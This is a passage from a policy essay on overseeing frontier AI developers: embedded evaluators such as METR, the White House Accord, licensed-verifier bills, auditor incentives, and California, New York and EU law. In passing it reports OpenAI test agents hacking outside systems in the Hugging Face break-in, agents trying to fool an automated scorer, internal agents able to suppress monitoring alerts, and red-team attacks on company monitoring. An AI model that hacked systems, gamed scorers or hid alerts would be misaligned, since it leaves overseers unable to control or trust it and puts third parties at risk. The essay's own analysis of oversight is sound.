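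Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers passed on. The effect on their former colleagues may be much the same either way. Employees who believe Korbak have a reason to tell METR as little as possible, and so do those who believe OpenAI but aren't sure exactly what the rule forbids. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

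It would help if OpenAI told its staff in writing which subjects they may always discuss with an assessor, and promised not to punish them for doing so. A company's promise is weaker than legal protection, but employees would no longer have to guess what they may say.

### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay appeared four days after Amodei's proposal and a month before Anthropic announced its terms.

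Some of Gyges's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside by that standard.

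On revocable authority Gyges is simply right. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave.

The complaint about staffing was also fair. Two and a half people took eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. Six people can do more, but Anthropic's engineers produce code far faster than six evaluators could read it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, so money is not the obvious obstacle. METR also has to find people who understand frontier models as well as the labs' own researchers do, and many of those people already work at a lab or have friends who do. Stricter rules on social ties would make this shortage worse, at least for a few years.

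The case against METR's independence is weaker on money and on what it has published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic when METR had something to lose. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and loose measurement of answers. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access, so the criticism does not seem to have harmed METR much.

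METR has also spent time inside both companies trying to defeat their safeguards. One of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. The evaluators found new weaknesses both times. Finding flaws that a company's own security staff have missed takes skill and persistence, even if the evaluator has friends at the company.

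Still, the terms behind METR's publications vary a lot, so readers need to check them each time. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved. METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests. METR put a note about this at the top, but a reader who saw only a headline about an independent METR evaluation could easily assume that METR had the same freedom as in November.

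Admitting outsiders also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. Thieves seeking a lab's secrets can also target evaluators who know them, which is one practical reason to have evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment.

METR claims less for itself than its critics sometimes suggest. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Transluce calls its OpenAI pilot a first step and writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public accountability. It hopes for broader and deeper access in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly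 as an essential part of the deal. The evaluators and their critics therefore agree on quite a lot, and disagree mainly about whether weak access today will lead to stronger access later or give the companies an excuse to stop there.

### How bank examiners differ

Gyges objects most sharply to the comparison with banking that Amodei made when proposing embedded evaluators. Amodei cited the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent.

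US bank examiners work on site in a similar way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the agency that supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones all year round, where they read internal records and get to know the staff. But these examiners have legal powers that METR does not have.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Resident examiners at a large US bank |
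|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | Anthropic | OpenAI | A federal agency, under statute |
| What can it see? | Most of what the company's own risk team sees | The models, training runs and records agreed for each assignment | All the bank's affairs; they can question staff under oath |
| When? | Continuously, before and after release | For limited periods, during training and internal use | Continuously |
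| What can it publish? | Its conclusions, without the evidence Anthropic removes | Its conclusions, subject to redactions and possible delays | Almost nothing, though the agency publishes formal orders |
| What can it stop? | Nothing | Nothing | The agency can halt a practice, fine the bank or remove executives |

METR's findings are more public than those of the bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. Even the bank being examined may not release them. Examiners can be effective without publishing because their agency can act on what they find. METR's only power is to tell people what it finds, so a redaction takes away part of that power.

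Banks pay the fees that fund the Comptroller's office, but few people conclude that its examiners work for the banks, because a bank can't refuse to pay or choose a cheaper examiner. METR avoids payment so that Anthropic can't influence it by threatening to cut its income. But Anthropic could still threaten to withdraw METR's access, which would leave METR with far less to report.

Congress could bring METR's position much closer to an examiner's without changing its staff's daily work. It would have to give evaluators a right of entry that the company can't withdraw and let a public agency read the unredacted findings. The agency would also need the power to act on those findings, whether or not the evaluators worked for the government.

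Even then, the agency might not act in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not pushed it hard enough to fix the problems they did identify.

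## Auditors hired by the companies: the White House Accord and bills to license verifiers

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI), agreeing to let outside auditors examine their safety controls. Unlike bank examiners, these auditors are chosen by the companies and have no legal powers. A bill in Congress would require auditors to have a government licence, but the companies would still choose them.

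### Four layers and no penalty

The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
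2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of the above and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

This structure is sensible, and many developers lacked parts of it. The year before, Stelling and colleagues had found that seven of twelve companies' safety policies scored zero on internal audit.

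The accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text says laws might eventually make sense.

That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people doing the second layer's job, and its leaders didn't listen to them. The board committee is supposed to step in when executives ignore warnings, but it can only act on the warnings it receives.

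Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. But separate talks on a bipartisan bill had also stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and the Senate then left Washington until after the November elections.

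### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff watching over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An outside auditor, hired but not necessarily at work | End of December 2026 |
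| A public plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards that those controls must meet | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

Each company hires its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check, so the first auditors may have little more than a plan to examine. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

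A company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The closest thing to a legal risk may come from the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. The commission can pursue companies that deceive their customers, which might include one that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but it would have a harder time building a case against a company that hired a weak one.

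Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators at work inside them, so the auditor deadline probably asks more of the other four.

### What a serious audit would require

The commitment to "hire an external auditor" could cover anything from a week of testing a public chatbot to months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written before the accord, defines the auditor's job as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information.

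They would have auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, models and data being stolen or tampered with, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The audit should also cover the whole company, including its computing hardware, decision-making and internal use of models. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's products would have had no reason to look at the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

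Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, relying heavily on what the company supplies | The best of existing practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
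| 2 | How risky the company's practices are as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | More than level 2, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

At the two levels available now, a company determined to mislead its auditor might succeed. Readers of the first audits under the accord should know this, because many people assume that a clean audit rules out fraud. Financial auditors have struggled with this misunderstanding for decades.

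The proposal would give auditors access to the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and governance records, and would let them interview staff. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. Findings would lapse automatically once the facts behind them changed, because an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

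Brundage and colleagues would leave most of this work to private auditors, because governments have trouble hiring enough experts and keeping up with the technology. But they want a public body to supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would gain from a growing market for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Brundage and colleagues do propose rules that would bind those organisations, such as waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers.

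### Letting a government license the auditors

The accord lets each company decide who is qualified. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed an alternative called regulatory markets. A government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, which the government can hold to account if its methods don't work. Recent bills call such regulators independent verification organizations.

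Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, proposed a voluntary version called private governance. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes how a developer that opts in and meets a licensed body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

Supporters of both versions argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the labs do, and that detailed laws will soon be out of date. Competing private bodies could change their tests without waiting for a new law. Fathom, a nonprofit that turned Ball's idea into a model law, also points to the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate.

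State legislatures have started to test the idea, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recounts. California's SB 813 followed Ball's bargain closely. It would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut enacted a milder version that spring as a multi-year pilot. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

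The difference between the California and Connecticut versions matters most when a verifier makes a mistake. A full shield would prevent an injured person from suing the developer over a risk the verifier missed. In Connecticut, a court can still examine the evidence and give the certificate little weight.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal version is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the July version, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and every "very large" developer would have to retain one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer is "very large" if it has revenue above $5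 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

The verifier would continuously assess whether the developer was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level and could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

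This emergency power looks like a response to the shutdown of Fable 5, though its drafters may not have had that episode in mind. It would give developers protections that Anthropic lacked in June. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

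The weakest part is the standard, under which mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, so one that wants to please its client has a lot of leeway. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, sees the lack of detailed technical standards as a strength because it lets the tests improve. Both points seem partly right, but a flexible standard makes the verifier's independence much more important.

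The spending threshold also means that a developer that reaches the frontier on a smaller budget would not need a verifier. If its model were above the bill's computing threshold, it would still have to publish information and report serious incidents. As the summary describes the power, the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

| | Auditor under the accord | Licensed verifier under the July FRONTIER Act |
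|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | The company | The company, from those the government licenses |
| What can it see? | Whatever the company agrees to show | Unredacted materials, records and assessments |
| When? | After hiring by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | At any time, including during internal use |
| What can it publish? | The listed commitments require nothing | Its findings go to officials in an emergency; the developer publishes a separate annual audit, with redactions |
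| What can it stop? | Nothing | Nothing itself; the Commerce Secretary can act on its referral |

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December it would no longer override stronger state laws, but Obernolte, its original Republican sponsor, had not formally joined the new version.

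Two rival proposals had appeared that week. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent verifiers, but would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies instead of using private verifiers. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve.

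Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time held, AI models would by then complete tasks about 32 times as long as those they could complete when the law passed. The July FRONTIER Act gave officials only 180 days to write the licensing rules, but that is still about as long as the lead that open-weight developers have been closing.

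### Can a company buy a lenient audit?

Auditors have a reason to avoid upsetting a company that can replace them, even if nobody offers a bribe, because they can see which audit firms get hired again.

Credit ratings are the best-known example. From the 1970s, agencies such as Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, not the investors who relied on them. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities could approach several agencies and hire the most generous. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities.

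But the agencies also made honest mistakes. Their models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and many investors who were risking their own money made the same error. So we can't tell from the crisis how many of the bad ratings the fees caused.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat can separate the two much better. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. The state approved the auditors, so Gujarat already had something like licensed verifiers. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

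They worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants over two years. A random 233 of them got a new system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

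The other plants kept the old system, and the engineers measured their pollution too. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The difference held even for firms that audited plants in both groups, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest auditors. The plants' pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

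The Gujarat study is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt what they report, even when a government approves the auditors. It doesn't show which change had the most effect, because the plants got them all together. A lenient AI auditor would also be harder to catch than a lenient auditor in Gujarat. An engineer can return to a chimney and take the reading again, but nobody can repeat a judgement about catastrophic risk and know which answer was correct.

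Another weakness of the AI audit market is that it has only a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues trace the audit failures at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard partly to auditors that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many AI assessors are also small, which makes them vulnerable to depending on the companies they test.

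### Changing who picks and who pays

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the Gujarat remedies might work for AI. Suppose an auditor finds a serious flaw in a model and must either report it or pass the model.

If the company picks its own auditor, reporting the flaw carries a 50% chance of losing $20 million in future business, an expected cost of $10 million. Passing the model carries a 5% chance that someone later exposes the failure, which would cost the auditor $40 million in penalties and lost work, for an expected cost of $2 million. An auditor that cares only about money would therefore pass the model.

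| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of passing | Better for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company picks and pays | $10 million | $2 million | Passing, by $8 million |
| A pool pays, but the company picks | $10 million | $2 million | Passing, by $8 million |
| Random assignment, but the company pays | $1 million | $2 million | Reporting, by $1 million |
| Random assignment and a pool | $0 | $2 million | Reporting, by $2 million |
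| The same, with a 25% chance of exposure | $0 | $10 million | Reporting, by $10 million |

The $1 million in the third row represents the trouble the company could still cause by disputing the bill. In this example, pooled payment achieves nothing by itself, because an auditor that the company drops gets no money from the pool either. Pooling does prevent a company from rewarding leniency with a larger fee, and a pool can pay enough for thorough work. But who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays it. For example, METR takes no money from Anthropic but still depends on Anthropic's permission for access.

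Random assignment removes most of the conflict of interest, but it requires several auditors who can all do the job. At present, a specialist in biological risks might be assigned to investigate whether a model is deceiving its developer. Consortia could help, and the FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialised work. Random assignment would also weaken the competition that supporters of licensed verifiers value, although a regulator could preserve some of it by assigning more work to auditors whose findings had held up.

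Winning political support for assigning auditors to AI companies may be harder than designing the system. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider assigning credit rating agencies to complex securities, so that banks would no longer choose who rated them. The commission never adopted such a system.

As the last row shows, even a randomly assigned auditor gains little from an expensive search for flaws unless someone checks its work. In AI audits, a second team could repeat a sample of the tests, or officials could plant a known fault and see whether the auditor found it. Either check would catch a lazy auditor, though it wouldn't fully test the auditor's judgement.

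### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that covers a dangerous developer has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to send in a demanding auditor. The Institute for Law and AI notes that insurers benefit directly when policyholders become safer after buying a policy, which is why car insurers pay for safety training and devices that monitor driving.

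In the same invented example, suppose the flaw adds two percentage points to the chance of a claim that uses up the whole policy. If the policy covers $1 billion, ignoring the flaw costs the insurer an expected $20 million. Demanding a repair might drive the developer to a rival insurer, at an expected cost of $10 million, so the insurer should demand it. With only $100 million of cover, ignoring the flaw would cost an expected $2 million, and the insurer would do better to keep quiet. The two costs are equal at $500 million of cover. A law that required insurance but set the minimum too low would give the insurer the same conflict of interest it was meant to remove.

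Insurance also works as oversight only if somebody can sue the developer. SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, which would have reduced the losses their insurers might have to cover. A state that wants insurers to monitor developers should therefore be wary of shielding those developers from liability.

Insurers may not yet know enough to do the job. They had trouble pricing coverage for cyberattacks because companies kept most incidents quiet, according to the Institute for Law and AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. CSIS recommends licensed verifiers to give insurers that information. Insurers would then still need verifiers, and would have a reason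 to want honest ones.

An insurer cannot pay out more than it has, so it may be unable to cover the largest disasters. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover them and charge developers a fee that rises with the risk. Participation would be mandatory above a certain scale of training. This would give developers a financial reason to reduce even very large risks, provided the government could estimate them.

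## Oversight by law: California, New York and the European Union

The six companies that signed the White House Accord can stop following it at any time, but they must comply with California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and the European Union's AI Act. The two state laws mainly require developers to explain their safety practices and report serious incidents. Only the EU law lets a regulator take a dangerous model off the market, and only within the EU.

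### What California makes developers publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

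A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part.

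Most leading developers already had safety policies of this kind, but SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its own. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

A company can still weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it.

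SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The office keeps them confidential, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect the models.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in have counted?

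A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone is hurt or killed, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk.

The July break-in hurt nobody, and there is no sign that it cost close to $1 billion. It could still qualify under the last part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. That part excludes tests designed to produce such deception. California could argue that the exclusion does not apply because OpenAI's test was meant to produce hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that its agents had no control to get around, because the automated scorer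 they were trying to fool did not exist.

The deadline would have made little difference anyway, because OpenAI announced the break-in a day after contacting Hugging Face. Its more serious failure was missing the earlier warnings, and a reporting deadline starts only when the developer recognises that it has an incident.

The public will not see individual reports either. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year from January 2027.

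### Which whistleblowers the law protects

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. It prohibits developers from punishing them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

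The list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said the company had cited how Korbak communicated with METR. SB 53 might have protected Korbak for giving the same information to the attorney general, but it does not clearly protect a conversation with METR. Now that the leading labs have evaluators in their offices, adding those evaluators to the list would be a simple and useful amendment.

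### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, giving the act the same thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same publication duties.

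The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the state's financial regulator will run the scheme, and developers will pay its costs. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation. But the amendment has no whistleblower section.

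A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly lists the company's name, addresses, principal owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but it does not let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

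### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. They must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

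A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. Companies that sign and follow it have an accepted way to show that they comply, while others must show the Commission some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the act, whereas a company that doesn't join the White House Accord has no obligations under it.

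| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million of revenue | The same | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| What developers publish | Safety framework; risk summaries at release | The same | Little on safety; most documents go to the Commission |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
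| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle serious risks | No section of its own | A reporting tool, and an EU directive against retaliation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
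| Can it stop a release? | No | Not on safety grounds | Yes, within the EU |

State penalties are much smaller than the EU's. A company with $65 billion of annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had passed by July, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be nearly $2 billion. A state penalty might embarrass a developer, but it would hardly affect a decision about a major release.

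### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a developer can be fined for refusing an information request. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

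The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not say which companies had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

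On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents.

In October Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had questioned both companies about the summer's break-ins because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Those questions may have been the August requests or a later round. The Commission has not announced a compulsory evaluation of a model or an order to restrict one.

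Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never planned to sell the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the act requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks arising from a model's development. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers could already use when the attack began.

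The Commission therefore has a better case over Sol than over the prototype. Even if it won the argument about the prototype, its strongest remedy would be to keep the model off the European market, where it was never going to be released, and OpenAI could go on using it in San Francisco.

### What California has to prove against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the older laws let a court order a company to change its conduct.

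The unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and California needs to prove only one of these. To prove fraud, it must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to find a customer who believed them and lost money. In its complaint, California contrasts OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments and close monitoring with the warnings the company missed before the break-in. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies.

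OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference would matter most if OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete. Because SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, OpenAI may have had no duty to report many of the undisclosed incidents, even confidentially.

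Public nuisance is harder to prove. California must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. An attack on one company might not be enough, so the complaint also describes other attacks, including some on foreign government databases of health information, and argues that unsafe tests threaten anything connected to the internet. California courts have accepted a similar theory against companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers.

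OpenAI can reply that it has shut down the prototype and improved its monitoring, so no nuisance remains for a judge to end. But the complaint also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major lab has found. That may be true, and Anthropic's own break-ins support it, but it would not excuse misleading statements if OpenAI made them.

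The parties also disagree about basic facts. The complaint says OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's published timeline says its own staff found the evidence and made the first call. The complaint also says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. In a lawsuit, a judge can order OpenAI to give the state internal records that it has not handed over voluntarily. Access to those records may be the most useful result of the case, whoever wins.

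Each defendant faces a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counts 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe up to $400,000 combined. If it counts every misleading communication, the total could be far higher. California courts counted that way in a case over pelvic mesh implants, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices.

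### The nonprofits and the Federal Trade Commission

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's AI company from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits too were relying on California's unfair competition rules, and on the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

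As private plaintiffs under that law, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that a medical association could sue after diverting staff time to fight an insurer's policy. The nonprofits could point to similar spending. They would then have to show that developing frontier models is itself unlawful or unfair, although no law forbids it.

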